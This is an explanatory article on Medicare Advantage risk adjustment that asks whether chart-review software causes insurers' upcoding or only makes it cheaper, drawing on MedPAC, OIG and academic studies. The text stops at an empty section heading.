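# Does AI cause upcoding in Medicare Advantage, or only speed it up?

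## How recorded diagnoses become payments, and what the question asks

Medicare is the United States' federal health insurance programme, chiefly for people aged 65 and over. Under traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service. People can instead choose Medicare Advantage (MA), in which the government pays a private insurer a monthly amount per member and the insurer covers the member's care out of that money. About 35.5 million people, 55 percent of everyone eligible, were in an MA plan in February 2026, according to *Medicare Advantage* (2026), a set of charts from MedPAC, the independent commission that advises Congress on Medicare payment. MedPAC's yearly status report, *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), projects payments of $615 billion to MA plans in 2026.

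The monthly payment to an insurer rises with the diagnoses in a member's records, so insurers have a reason to search those records for conditions that doctors did not report. Some now use software for the search, from simple keyword rules to language models. Whether the software causes overcoding or only makes an existing practice cheaper depends partly on how the payment formula rewards a diagnosis and partly on what "causes" means.

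### From a diagnosis to a payment

Medicare pays a plan a base rate multiplied by a risk score. The base rate starts from the plan's bid, which is its estimate of the cost of covering an average member. The government compares the bid with a benchmark for the county, which the law sets at 95 to 115 percent of local spending in traditional Medicare, before any quality bonus. Nearly every plan bids below the benchmark and receives its bid plus a "rebate", typically 65 or 70 percent of the difference. The rebate pays for extra benefits, such as dental care, and for some of the plan's overheads and profit.

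The risk score predicts how much a member will cost relative to the average person in traditional Medicare, who scores 1.0. It is meant to stop insurers from profiting by avoiding sick people. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the programme, calculates the score from age, sex, a few other facts such as eligibility for Medicaid, and the previous year's diagnoses. It sorts the diagnosis codes that predict cost into hierarchical condition categories (HCCs), each of which adds a set amount to the score. "Hierarchical" means that only the most severe category in a family counts. For example, chronic kidney disease has four categories, so a plan gains nothing by recording stage 3 for a member who already has stage 4 on file, but it does gain by recording stage 5.

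CMS calculates the value of each category from traditional Medicare claims. According to its *Medicare Managed Care Manual Chapter 7* (2014), CMS regresses each person's total spending in one year on their demographic factors and the conditions in their claims from the year before. The coefficient on a condition is the extra spending associated with it, which CMS divides by average predicted spending to convert dollars into the units of the score.

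MedPAC gives an example from 2022 of an 80-year-old man who is not eligible for Medicaid. His plan receives $6,726 a year based on demographics alone. Diabetes without complications adds $1,284, for a total of $8,010. Vascular disease adds another $3,620, raising the total by 45 percent to $11,630. Even if he has vascular disease, the plan receives that extra money only if someone records the condition and submits the code. The amount is close to the average for the 20 most common HCCs in MA, which MedPAC puts at about $3,400 a year.

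That arithmetic leaves out two steps, which KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), from a health policy research organisation, includes. In full:

payment = base rate × (raw risk score ÷ normalisation factor) × (1 − 0.059)

The normalisation factor, 1.067 in KFF's example for 2026, keeps the average score at 1 from year to year. The 5.9 percent is the coding adjustment, a deduction that Congress requires because MA plans record more diagnoses than traditional Medicare does. KFF gives the example of a 73-year-old man with diabetes and heart failure, in a plan that receives $12,000 for an average person. His raw score of 1.034 becomes 0.912 after both steps, and the plan receives $10,943. If a search of his chart then finds morbid obesity, his raw score rises by 0.186 and the payment rises to $12,911.

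CMS's coding adjustment takes the same share from every plan's scores, including those of plans that code no more heavily than traditional Medicare. It only slightly reduces what a plan gains from recording one more diagnosis. In KFF's example, the obesity diagnosis would bring about $2,092 without the adjustment and brings $1,968 with it. CMS has never cut more than the legal minimum, though the law allows it to, and it is keeping the minimum for 2027, as Becker's Payer Issues' *CMS hikes Medicare Advantage rate 2.48% for 2027* reports.

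Competition also pushes insurers to record more diagnoses. MedPAC gives a hypothetical example of two plans with identical members who cost $900 a month each. The plan that records fewer diagnoses has an average risk score of 0.97 and earns a monthly rebate of $15 per member. The plan that records more has an average score of 1.03 and earns $52, so it can offer better benefits and attract the other plan's customers. This puts insurers that would rather not pursue extra diagnoses at a disadvantage, whatever tools they or their competitors use.

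CMS can also change which diagnoses count. Between 2024 and 2026, it phased in V28 of the formula to replace V24, the version in force in 2022. V28 dropped or limited the value of conditions that MA plans recorded far more often than traditional Medicare's doctors did. It also narrowed the vascular disease category, and KFF notes that many of the codes once in that category no longer affect payment. The $3,620 in MedPAC's example is therefore the amount for 2022.

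### Why the two programmes record different amounts

Traditional Medicare pays doctors mostly by procedure. Each claim needs a diagnosis that justifies the service, but further diagnoses usually add nothing to the fee, so a doctor treating a diabetic patient's knee has little financial reason to record the diabetes. Accountable care organisations are one exception. These groups of providers share in any savings they make, so they benefit from higher risk scores. But they lack Medicare Advantage plans' main tools for finding diagnoses, and CMS caps the growth of their scores.

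Incomplete diagnosis records in traditional Medicare also distort the prices. When a condition goes unreported, the regression assigns its cost to the other factors, which inflates their values. An MA plan with complete records then applies those inflated values to a longer list of conditions. So even a plan whose codes are all accurate can receive more than its members would have cost the government in traditional Medicare.

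This gap, called coding intensity, is how much higher MA members' risk scores are than they would be in traditional Medicare, whatever the reason. MedPAC projects that it will be about 10 percent in 2026, before the coding adjustment is applied. The commission lists more thorough documentation and fraudulent submissions among the causes, and says the causes often can't be separated with the available data.

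In one study that MedPAC cites, Kronick and colleagues (2025) found obesity 96 percent more often, and stage 3 kidney disease 56 percent more often, in the diagnoses that MA plans submitted than in traditional Medicare's. In another, Oseran and colleagues (2025) used medical records and laboratory results and found that neither obesity nor chronic kidney disease was more common among MA members. Together, the studies make it unlikely that MA members are simply sicker in those two respects. They don't settle whether traditional Medicare's doctors leave out real obesity or MA plans add obesity that the charts don't support, and both could easily be happening.

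"Upcoding", a looser term, means recording more diagnoses, or more severe ones, to raise payment. People apply it both to codes that the medical record does not support and to accurate codes that nobody would have reported without the money. Only the first kind breaks Medicare's rules. Unsupported codes do not always add to coding intensity, because a mistake that doctors make equally often in both programmes does not change the gap between them. MedPAC says the overlap between rule-breaking codes and coding intensity is unknown.

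### What a plan may submit

MedPAC estimates that two tools plans use, health risk assessments and chart reviews, accounted for about half of coding intensity in 2023 and about $34 billion in payments that year. A health risk assessment is a questionnaire or visit that can add diagnoses, often initiated by the plan and done in the member's home. A chart review is a search of existing medical records for diagnoses the provider did not report. Chart review has legitimate uses, since a doctor may document a condition but leave it off the claim, or the claim form may run out of fields. Some plans also use it to delete codes that the chart doesn't support, which is called two-way review. Several lawsuits allege that insurers looked only for codes to add.

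The other half of coding intensity comes from arrangements such as paying doctors to confirm a list of suspected diagnoses, or giving medical groups a share of the plan's revenue. Software may help draw up such a list, but paying the doctor doesn't require software.

A diagnosis counts only if it arises from a hospital admission, hospital outpatient treatment, or a face-to-face appointment with a doctor or another clinician (live video qualifies). The medical record of that encounter must document the diagnosis, and CMS's *Contract-Level 15 Risk Adjustment Data Validation Medical Record Reviewer Guidance* (2020) adds that the record must be "clear and unambiguous". The coding must also follow the official guidelines for the International Classification of Diseases, the standard list of diagnosis codes. The edition of the guidelines in force since 1 October 2026, hosted by the Centers for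 Disease Control and Prevention, has a separate section on outpatient coding (CDC 2026). Under the long-standing rule for outpatient visits, a coder may report conditions that exist at the time and that need or affect the patient's care, but may not report a disease as current once it is over.

The inspector general of the health department audited acute stroke diagnoses that appeared on a single physician's record, with no matching hospital record, and found 96 percent of them in error. Most of these patients had presumably had a stroke in the past, and the right code for them was "history of stroke", which adds nothing to the risk score. A doctor's office can make this mistake without software, but a program that matches the word "stroke" in a note could make it thousands of times.

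The manual also requires a plan to delete a submitted code once an internal review finds that it doesn't meet the rules. A plan that searches only for missing codes seldom finds codes it has to delete. Outside checks have been limited. MedPAC reports that CMS recovered $13.7 million from its audits of 37 contracts for 2007 and did no audits for the next three payment years.

### Three claims in one sentence

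"AI causes upcoding" can mean at least three things:

1. A given code would not have reached Medicare without the software.
2. The software increases the volume of a practice that insurers already had.
3. The software produces a new kind of unsupported code, or pursues an aim that nobody at the firm chose.

The first is a claim about single codes, and it is weaker than it sounds. It can be true of a code that is entirely proper. It can also be false of a code that the software did find, because the plan would have got the same diagnosis some other way. MedPAC's count for 2022 gives an idea of how often that happens. Chart reviews identified 33.2 million HCCs among MA members that year, and for all but 9.0 million of them an ordinary record of a hospital or physician encounter carried the same condition. Abolishing chart review would have left the payment for the other 24 million or so untouched.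 Even the 9.0 million is a ceiling on what chart-review software added, since the count does not separate software from human readers, and an insurer without the software might have hired more readers. (The ceiling does not cover software that prompts doctors during a visit, whose suggestions end up on ordinary claims.)

A direct test of the first claim would be to give human coders and the software the same charts and instructions, then compare their codes. Researchers would also have to determine whether anyone would have opened those charts without the software, which bears on the second claim.

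The economics of the second claim are simple. Reviewing a chart pays when

*p* × *v* > *c*

where *p* is the chance of finding a new payable code, *v* is what the code is worth after any expected repayment, and *c* is the cost of the review. Suppose *v* is $3,400, the average above, and a human review costs $34 (an invented figure). Then the review pays if one chart in a hundred yields a code. Cut the cost to $3.40 and one in a thousand is enough. Software can also work on *p*, by picking out the charts most likely to pay, and MedPAC says that some plans and vendors appear to use artificial intelligence for exactly this. None of it requires a new motive. The firm wants revenue-producing charts, and the model ranks them.

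The natural comparison is with MA coding under the same incentive but without the software, either in the years before language software or at insurers that still relied on human readers. If coding intensity grew as fast before the software as it has since, the software can hardly be the main source of the growth, though it may have sustained growth that would otherwise have ended when insurers ran out of charts that were cheap to review. A jump in coding intensity when insurers adopted the software would favour the second claim, provided that nothing else changed at the same time, but something usually did, such as the pandemic or the arrival of V28.

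Testing the third claim requires looking at the kinds of error rather than the volume, and at what happens to those errors when the tool stays the same and the incentive changes. Researchers could set the same program to look for codes to delete, or watch it after a diagnosis loses its payment value, as many vascular codes did under V28. If the program keeps proposing the same unsupported diagnosis when nobody earns anything by it, the fault lies in the software. If the diagnosis disappears from the plan's submissions as soon as it stops paying, the firm's financial interest was probably driving the error. But submissions show only what the firm let through. A model might propose the unpaid code as often as before while a later filter discards it, so the software's own output is better evidence.

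Comparing firms that use the same tool helps separate the tool's effects from those of the firms' decisions. If the same odd error turns up at every customer of one vendor, the product is probably the cause. Large differences between those customers more likely result from what each firm decided, such as how confident the program must be before it proposes a code, whether a human checks the proposal, and whether the work includes deleting codes. The comparison is imperfect because insurers choose their vendors and settings, and an insurer that wants aggressive software may well have aggressive contracts with its doctors too.

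The hardest thing to establish is that nobody chose a program's aim, because that takes evidence from inside the firm about what people asked for and what they knew. An insurer that orders a search for profitable codes has chosen the aim, however ingenious the program is. The case is less clear when a vendor trains a model on years of codes that earlier reviewers added. If those reviewers only added codes and never removed any, the model will learn to add codes, even if no one wrote that down as a goal. I would count that as the firm's old practice in a new form, unless the model's proposed codes are unsupported by the charts more often than the codes it learned from.

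## How chart-review software works and what it changes

Before a plan can search its members' charts, it has to decide whose charts to fetch, get them from the doctors and make them readable. After the search, someone has to turn each finding into a code, check it and send it to CMS. Software now plays a part in all of these steps, and at some firms it did before large language models arrived. *Billions in Estimated Medicare Advantage Payments From Chart Reviews Raise Concerns* (2019), an HHS Office of Inspector General study of 2016 records, describes plans hiring vendors who examine charts with trained staff or "artificial intelligence software".

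At most steps, the software follows a rule that the plan or its vendor chose. *Unburdening Clinical Coding With NLP*, an article by Advantasure, which sells chart review to insurers, describes plans setting the program's clinical and business rules to fit their "risk adjustment strategy". Those settings can matter more than the program's quality because they determine which of its findings reach Medicare.

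### Choosing and fetching the charts

An insurer receives claims from its doctors but usually not the notes behind them, so a review begins with a "chase list" of charts to request. Analysts used to build the list from simple rules, such as picking members whose records showed heart failure last year but not this year. Software now ranks charts by what they are likely to yield. *How NLP with AI Complemented by Professional Human Coders Improves Risk Adjustment* claims that better targeting raises the average revenue per chart by 15 to 20 percent. It is a sales presentation by Ketelsen and Kumar, who were executives of Ciox Health, a company that retrieves and codes charts.

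The plan decides how the software ranks charts. A list sorted by expected new revenue will leave out charts whose only error is an unsupported diagnosis code. The same software could put those charts at the top, for example by looking for stroke diagnoses with no hospital record, but the plan's only financial benefit would be a lower risk of repayment.

Fetching charts used to require phone calls, faxes and visits to doctors' offices. Vendors now also pull records directly from electronic systems. Repeated requests annoy doctors, a problem the industry calls "provider abrasion". But once a plan has a chart, it can run new software over it as often as it likes without contacting anyone, which Ketelsen and Kumar list among the attractions of searching charts a second time.

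Many charts arrive as scanned pages. Human coders can read the images directly, but a program needs text, so optical character recognition first converts each page into text. Wolters Kluwer's *Innovative tools to support retrospective risk adjustment chart review and regulatory audits* describes a product that works this way. A bad scan can cause errors that later steps will not correct. If the conversion drops the "no" from "no evidence of cancer", the search will report a disease that the doctor had ruled out. The vendor or the plan decides how poor a page must be before a person reads it instead of the program.

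### Finding a condition in the text

Coders used to find diagnoses by reading the whole chart. The simplest software searches for a list of keywords instead, but it has trouble with clinicians' abbreviations and misspellings. *Extracting a stroke phenotype risk factor from Veteran Health Administration clinical reports*, a 2016 study, gives examples: "PAD" can stand for peripheral artery disease or "pain and distress", "diabetes" is misspelled as "diabeetes", and "PHx: HTN" means a past history of hypertension.

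Natural language processing (NLP), software that extracts meaning from free text, is meant to deal with this. Some NLP still uses rules written by people, but these are more elaborate and take account of the section of the note and the words around a term. Other NLP learns from examples. Developers give a model thousands of notes labeled with the right answers, and it learns which patterns of words go with which answers. *Deep Learning Models to Predict Diagnostic and Billing Codes* trained a model this way on 139,161 notes from a family medicine practice.

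The diagnosis codes used to train such a model strongly influence which codes it proposes. In that study, notes averaged 195 words and visits averaged 1.3 codes. A model trained on those codes learns to predict what clinicians billed for, and a condition they discussed but didn't bill for counts as absent. Training on a plan's chart reviews that only add codes would bias the model in the opposite direction, toward proposing too many.

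A large language model needs no examples of the task because it has already learned from a large body of general text. A user gives it the note and a question in ordinary English. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), a preprint on extracting structured data from hospital discharge summaries, reports that current models can interpret medical abbreviations and reasoning without explicit instruction, though even the best models made mistakes. Its developers spent most of their design effort defining the categories. They kept costs down by using the cheapest model that met their quality requirements, and simple rules where a language model was unnecessary.

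Commercial products also mix methods. Tracey Bradberry, a vice president at Cotiviti, which codes charts for insurers, recommends language models for common conditions and rule-based NLP for rare ones. Her main argument for the rules is that each proposed code traces back to specific evidence in the chart, whereas a language model's output may not. Cotiviti sells rule-based NLP, so she has an interest in the comparison, but traceability matters to anyone who later has to defend a code to an auditor. According to a trade-press opinion piece (HIT Consultant, 2026), when a program does not tie a diagnosis to a visit, coders have to work out which visit supports it and whether anyone managed the condition there.

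(Some tools go further and suggest conditions that nobody wrote down, working from prescriptions or test results. They raise separate problems, which come later.)

### "No sign of" and "history of"

Chart-review software has to work out whether a patient has a disease named in the chart, which is harder than finding the name. IQVIA, a health data company that sells such software, gives examples of phrases a program must interpret: a patient "denies any breathlessness", her mother died from a heart attack, a man has "possible pneumonia". An outpatient coder could not submit a diagnosis based on any of these. Human coders interpret such phrases as they read. Rule-based software looks for cue words like "denies" near a condition and marks the condition as absent, but this fails when the same sentence mentions both a condition the patient denies and one the patient has.

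"History of" is harder, because doctors use it in two ways. A "history of stroke" usually means that the stroke is over, while a patient with a "history of diabetes" generally still has diabetes. The program can't tell these apart by grammar, so it needs medical knowledge and the official rule on which outpatient conditions count as current. CMS and the bodies that write the coding guidelines set that rule, but the vendor translates it into settings, and can do so strictly or loosely. For instance, Journal of AHIMA's *Natural Language Processing and the New Era of Risk Adjustment*, written by an IQVIA director, warns that listing a disease on a patient's "problem list" is not enough evidence that anyone is managing it. A program that accepts problem lists as evidence will find many more diagnoses than one that ignores them.

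*Automating Quality Measures for Heart Failure Using Natural Language Processing*, a 2018 evaluation at the Department of Veterans Affairs, shows that the older kind of software was much less accurate when it had to interpret context. The software found at least 97.8 percent of the mentions of heart failure drugs, but only 31 to 40 percent of the reasons a doctor had not prescribed one. At most about a third of the reasons it reported were correct.

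Advantasure lists common errors made by its own kind of software. The software reports cancer in patients who are no longer receiving treatment, and diabetes in patients whose confusing notes describe only pre-diabetes. It also accepts telehealth visits without evidence of both sound and video. Software can also miss real diagnoses, but every listed error would add a code that the plan should not submit, and many of those codes carry a payment.

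### How accurate the extraction is

A chart-review program's precision is the share of its findings that are correct, and its recall is the share of the conditions in the chart that it finds. Flagging more conditions usually raises recall and lowers precision. Researchers often combine the two measures into an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect program.

A systematic review found that the precision of automated coding ranged from under 10 percent to nearly 100 percent, according to *A hierarchical method to automatically encode Chinese diagnoses through semantic similarity estimation*, a 2016 paper. The older software could be very good on narrow tasks. In 2021, *Natural language processing for the assessment of cardiovascular disease comorbidities* reported precision above 95 percent when its program identified hypertension, abnormal blood fats and stroke in clinical notes.

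Recent results for language models are just as uneven. *Machine Learning as a Multifaceted Tool in Glomerular Diseases*, a 2026 review, describes a test in which GPT-4o and GPT-5 extracted features from pathology reports and made errors in about 5 percent of simple cases and 10 percent of complex ones. HCC Buddy (2026), a trade site for coders, reports on a study in the *International Journal of Obesity* that used a language model to look for four conditions in 350 hospital discharge summaries. Compared with the billing codes for the same admissions, the model had F1 scores between 0.815 and 0.948. People who reviewed all 350 summaries agreed with the model about type 2 diabetes 96.3 percent of the time.

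As HCC Buddy points out, a model's agreement with a billing code does not show that the record supports the diagnosis. If the code is wrong, a model that agrees with it is wrong too. Manual review is the better standard if the reviewers apply the coding rules and don't just ask whether the patient has the disease.

*Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring*, also published in 2026, reports a harder test. Like a Medicare risk score, the Charlson index gives each of a patient's illnesses a weight and adds up the weights. The researchers gave 17 language models the free-text diagnosis lists of 200 German orthopaedic patients and compared the results with the consensus of three clinicians, who had agreed closely with one another. Accuracy ranged from 34 to 79 percent and was lowest for the sickest group, at 34 to 56 percent. The models seldom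 made arithmetic mistakes. Gaps in medical knowledge accounted for 42 to 58 percent of the discrepancies, and another 22 to 32 percent came from lists too incomplete for anyone to classify.

The last result is discouraging because sick patients with long lists are the ones whose charts interest an insurer. But an index is wrong if any one of its parts is wrong, so it is a stricter test than asking about a single disease. All of these studies also tested research set-ups on short or specialised documents. A vendor's product, with its own rules and years of corrections, may do better on MA charts, or it may do worse because those charts are long and disordered. IQVIA claims more than 90 percent for both precision and recall, but it is reporting on a product it sells.

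Software that is highly accurate on each condition can still make frequent errors across a whole chart. The V28 formula has 115 condition categories, according to *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare*. If a program checks each chart for all of them and wrongly reports 1 percent of those that are absent, it will make about one false finding per chart, which someone has to catch.

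### From a finding to a submitted code

The next step turns the finding into a diagnosis code and the code into an HCC. Coders used to look both up. Advantasure puts the number of diagnosis codes at around 68,000, so software saves considerable time. CMS publishes the table that links codes to HCCs, so a plan has no discretion in that half of the step. Choosing the diagnosis code takes more judgement, especially with combination codes, which cover two related conditions. Ketelsen and Kumar say that NLP struggles with these and that human coders should concentrate on them.

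The software then sets the order in which people see the findings. Without it, coders find nothing payable in most of the charts they review. Wolters Kluwer's *Leveraging the right solution to disrupt current Risk Adjustment processes* claims that only 10 percent of reviewed charts contain codes that count for risk adjustment, and that a coder gets through 20 to 40 records a day (Advantasure's figure is about 60 cases). John Snow Labs, another vendor, offers to calculate each patient's risk score and rank patients by it. IQVIA's program alerts coders to "net-new" codes, meaning those not already on file. A plan can choose a different order, but a queue of net-new codes can't include any codes to delete, because those would already be on file.

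Coders also review suggested codes instead of searching the record for diagnoses. Each suggestion appears beside the passage that prompted it, and the coder accepts or rejects it, which takes one click in IQVIA's product. Advantasure claims that coders produce 20 to 30 percent more with NLP. IQVIA describes an insurer with about 200,000 MA members that reviewed charts over 25 percent more efficiently and identified 10 percent more payable diagnoses. Neither company offers a comparison group, and the additional diagnoses could include unsupported codes as well as supported ones that had been missed.

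Each firm decides how much of the software's output people check. Cotiviti's *Medical Record Coding* says that its coders review every finding its NLP makes. In a February 2025 letter, Senator Charles Grassley, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked UnitedHealth whether a trained reviewer confirms every diagnosis that its artificial intelligence identifies. Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealth Used ‘Aggressive’ Medicare Strategy* (2026) reports that the committee's majority staff later described the company's workforce for capturing diagnoses as "robust" and augmented by artificial intelligence. That description doesn't establish whether people check every diagnosis or only a sample.

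Software can record this step better than paper did. In Managed Healthcare Executive's *How AI Can Help Fix Medicare Advantage Coding* (2025), Michael Barr, a physician who advises a maker of such tools, describes a system that rates the evidence behind each suggestion. He says a firm or an auditor could, in theory, count how many codes people had accepted on weak evidence. Bradberry wants coders to record why they rejected a code, so that developers can correct a rule that is too broad. If a firm doesn't record these reasons, its coders will keep spending paid time on the same mistaken suggestions, whether they reject them or let them through.

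The plan then submits the accepted code to CMS as a chart review record, which is "linked" if it identifies the original visit and "unlinked" if it does not. In 2016, CMS let plans submit unlinked reviews, and a plan that did not know which procedure the doctor had performed could enter any procedure code as a default. The HHS Office of Inspector General found default codes on 67 percent of the unlinked reviews for which CMS used the procedure code to judge eligibility. It estimated that diagnoses found only on unlinked reviews brought plans $2.7 billion in 2017. Those diagnoses were still subject to the face-to-face rule, but CMS had no safeguard to enforce it. Better software can match a diagnosis to its visit, and Wolters Kluwer sells that function. The plan and CMS decide whether to require a match. CMS also requires plans to certify that their data are accurate, whatever tool they used.

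Some firms have asked doctors to amend their own records after a visit instead of submitting a chart review. The government alleged that Kaiser did this.

### Deleting codes

A program that lists the diagnoses in a chart can compare them with the codes the plan has already submitted. Diagnoses that appear only in the chart are candidates for adding, and codes that appear only in the submissions are candidates for deletion. The Journal of AHIMA article describes both as uses of the same software in the same workflow. Ketelsen and Kumar emphasize revenue, but they also describe a report of missing and incorrect codes together, and their checklist recommends "adds and deletes".

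Plans used chart reviews mostly to add diagnoses. The HHS Office of Inspector General counted roughly 41 million chart reviews from 2016 that added or deleted payable diagnoses, and 99.3 percent of them added diagnoses. The added diagnoses that appeared on no record of a service increased 2017 payments by an estimated $6.9 billion, while deletions reduced payments by $196.5 million. Of the MA contracts that gained money from chart reviews, 48 percent used none of them to delete a code. One contract gained $507.3 million from additions and lost $779,508 from deletions.

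Some of this imbalance has innocent causes. A plan needs only one good record to add a diagnosis, but before deleting one it has to make sure that no other record from the year supports it, so deletion takes more work. Providers may also omit codes more often than they invent them. The investigators did not check the added diagnoses against the charts, and they used data from only one of the two systems through which plans then reported diagnoses. Even so, a harmless explanation would have to account for hundreds of contracts under which plans found omitted diagnoses but not one unsupported diagnosis. It is more likely that many of these plans weren't looking for unsupported diagnoses, and better software would not have changed that.

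### What a cheaper search adds

At the average value of $3,400 per HCC, a review that costs a hypothetical $34 per chart breaks even if it finds one new HCC per 100 charts. At $3.40 per chart, it breaks even at one per 1,000. The break-even rate also depends on the condition, since the 20 most common HCCs range from about $1,000 to $5,500 a year in MedPAC's figures. At $34 per chart, a search for the lowest-valued of these has to succeed about once in 29 charts, and a search for the highest-valued about once in 162.

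What this does to the number of codes depends on how many charts lie between the old break-even point and the new one. Take an invented plan with a million charts, which it can sort into three groups before anyone reads them:

| Charts | Yield of new HCCs | New HCCs | Value | Cost at $34 each | Cost at $3.40 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 20 | 5,000 | $17.0 million | $3.4 million | $0.34 million |
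| 300,000 | 1 in 200 | 1,500 | $5.1 million | $10.2 million | $1.02 million |
| 600,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 300 | $1.02 million | $20.4 million | $2.04 million |

At $34 a chart, the plan reviews only the first group and submits 5,000 new HCCs. At $3.40, it also reviews the second group and submits another 1,500. It doesn't review the third group at either price. In both cases, the plan aims to review every chart that brings in more than the review costs. For the first 5,000 HCCs, the software's only effect is to save the plan $3.06 million. The plan would not have submitted the other 1,500 without the cheaper review, so in that sense the software caused them, though the calculation doesn't show whether the charts support them.

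Ketelsen and Kumar describe a project of this sort. Ciox ran its NLP software on about 100,000 charts that coders had already reviewed, had people check what the software found that the coders had missed, and reported about $6 million in extra revenue and a return of 8 to 1. If that ratio means revenue divided by cost, the second search cost about $7.50 a chart and brought in $60. At a cost of $34 a chart, it would still have made money, but revenue would have been less than twice the cost. At $70 it would have lost money, and the charts would not have been searched again.

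The presentation also claims that 1.5 HCCs were found per member across some 15,000 members. If that average covers everyone reviewed, the total would be about 22,500 HCCs, worth only about $270 each. One explanation is that most were already on file from another record, so finding them again changed no payment. As with MedPAC's count of chart-review HCCs, the number of findings is a poor guide to what the search added.

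Cotiviti claims much larger figures, with more than 10 million charts coded a year and more than $2 billion in additional revenue for its MA clients. That is roughly $200 a chart if the two numbers cover the same work, or about six times the $34 cost of human review, so human review would be profitable at that average. But the average covers charts that the plan had already picked out as promising. Software could still add revenue by making it cheaper to search the charts that the plan used to leave unread.

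Those charts also produce a higher share of false flags, regardless of anyone's motives. Suppose a program flags 95 percent of the charts that contain a new HCC and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. If one in 100 charts contains a new HCC, the program will flag 950 of 100,000 charts correctly and 4,950 wrongly, so about 16 percent of its flags are right. If only one in 1,000 does, it will flag 95 correctly and 4,995 wrongly, and fewer than 2 percent are right. The program is equally accurate on each type of chart in both cases, but in the second it has fewer new HCCs to find and about as many charts it could flag wrongly. So as searches get cheaper and plans extend them to lower-yield charts, they depend more on whoever checks the results.

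### How the firm's rules change the result

Suppose the software searches a set of charts and finds 100 missing codes and 60 unsupported ones that the plan has already submitted. Each code is worth one unit of payment, and all 160 findings are correct. A plan that does add-only review submits the 100 and ignores the 60, so its payment rises by 100 units. A plan that does two-way review submits the 100 and deletes the 60, so its payment rises by 40. The software's output is the same in both cases, so the 60-unit difference comes from the first plan's decision to keep codes that the software found to be unsupported. A plan could also keep those 60 units by deciding earlier not to have the software look for unsupported codes.

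The 100 additions are proper under either policy, so an auditor who checked only the new codes would find nothing wrong. The error is in the old codes, which people or other software may have added years before. It would be a mistake to blame the chart-review program for the overpayment, but the overpayment does let the add-only plan afford a bigger search, because its project brings in two and a half times as much revenue as the two-way plan's.

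Real programs also make false findings, so the firm must choose two more settings. The confidence threshold is the score a finding must reach before the program proposes it, and the confirmation rule determines whether a person must approve the proposal. Suppose a set of charts has 100 missing codes. At a strict threshold, the program proposes 80 of them and 20 false ones. At a loose threshold, it proposes 95 of them and 300 false ones. Suppose also that human coders accept every correct proposal and reject nine in ten false ones.

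| Threshold | Submitted without a human check | Submitted after a human check |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 codes, 20 unsupported | 82 codes, 2 unsupported |
| Loose | 395 codes, 300 unsupported | 125 codes, 30 unsupported |

All four cases use the same model, but the number of unsupported codes ranges from 2 to 300. Even with the human check, loosening the threshold adds 43 codes to the submission, 28 of them unsupported.

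A firm has a strong reason to choose the loose setting anyway. If a coder takes $5 worth of time to judge a proposal (another invented figure) and a correct one brings in $3,400, a proposal is worth checking even when it has only one chance in 680 of being right. Bradberry says that firms commonly tune this kind of software to flag more. She explains that a missed code costs revenue and may never be noticed, whereas a coder can reject a false one. She also argues that a full search followed by verification is safer in an audit.

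Her reasoning holds only if coders check the proposals well. Coders who see 300 false proposals for every 95 correct ones have to reject about three-quarters of them, all day, in software that may let them accept a code with one click. If they catch 80 percent of the false proposals instead of 90, the unsupported codes in the table's last cell double to 60. The firm also decides how many charts a coder must finish in a day and whether anyone reviews the accepted codes.

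Checking the software's proposed codes costs the plan money, while an unsupported code that gets past the check raises its revenue. If auditors examine one code in 20 and the plan repays only the errors they find, it keeps, on average, 95 percent of the extra revenue from unsupported codes. A plan that cared only about money would then spend very little on catching false proposals.

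## Coding growth before language software was common

From 1982 to 1999, Medicare paid private plans 95 percent of what an average person would have cost in traditional Medicare, adjusted for age, sex and similar facts but not for diagnoses. *Measuring Coding Intensity in the Medicare Advantage Program* (Kronick and Welch, 2014) cites an estimate that Medicare overpaid plans by about 11 percent in the late 1980s, because the people who joined were healthier than others of the same age and sex. Medicare began to use hospital diagnoses in 2000, but gave them little weight. In 2004 it introduced the HCC formula, which also counts diagnoses from doctors' offices, and by 2007 it applied the formula in full.

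The years from 2004 to about 2015 come closest to showing the effect of that incentive without language software, because people still seem to have done most of the chart reading. This is uncertain because evidence on when plans first used such software is limited.

### Separating coding from selection

Comparing average risk scores in MA and traditional Medicare gives a misleading picture of coding. In 2006, the average score across US counties was 0.898 in MA and 1.007 in traditional Medicare, so MA plans appeared to record less illness. By 2011, the averages were 0.980 and 1.003. Sicker people may have started to join MA, which economists call selection, or plans may have started to record more about the same kind of people. The two explanations cannot be distinguished from the averages alone.

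Geruso and Layton (2015), in *Upcoding*, got around the problem by averaging over everyone on Medicare in a county, whichever programme they were in. Moving people between programmes doesn't change how ill the county is. Take an invented county with 1,000 people on Medicare and an average score of 1.0. A hundred healthy people, who would each score 0.8 in traditional Medicare, move to MA. If the MA plans record the same diagnoses that traditional Medicare's doctors would have, the average among the 900 who stay rises to 1.022 and the average in MA is 0.8, but the county as a whole stays at 1.0. If the plans record enough extra to lift each new member's score by 0.064, the county's average rises to 1.0064. In symbols:

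county average = *r* + *ρ* × *θ*

Here *r* is what the average would be if everyone were in traditional Medicare, *θ* is the share of people in MA, and *ρ* is the coding difference. The slope of the county's average against its MA share is therefore *ρ*, however healthy or sick the people who switch. (If plans add more to some people's scores than to others', the slope gives the average for the people who switched.)

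To measure a slope, Geruso and Layton needed MA's share to change a lot, and by different amounts in different counties. It did after 2006, when Medicare added a drug benefit that people could get only through private insurers, many of which sold it together with MA. The average county's MA share rose from 7.1 percent in 2006 to 16.2 percent in 2011. Geruso and Layton compared each of 3,128 counties with itself over those years, after removing the trend common to all counties.

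The payment rules also made it possible to check the method. Risk scores use the previous year's diagnoses, so someone who switches to MA in January is scored on her traditional Medicare diagnoses for her whole first year. If coding is the cause, the county's average score should rise only in the year after people switch. The estimated same-year effect was 0.001, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect a year later was 0.064, with a standard error of 0.011, so the same people scored about 6.4 percent higher in MA than they would have in traditional Medicare.

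Worsening health does not appear to explain why scores rose in the counties where MA grew fastest. Geruso and Layton found no link between MA growth and deaths among people over 65, or between MA growth and new cancers, which they took from a registry that insurers don't control. The size of the effect also counts against this explanation. They calculate that about 39 percent of a county's Medicare population would have had to become diabetic for real illness to raise its scores by 6.4 percent.

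### The second year and after

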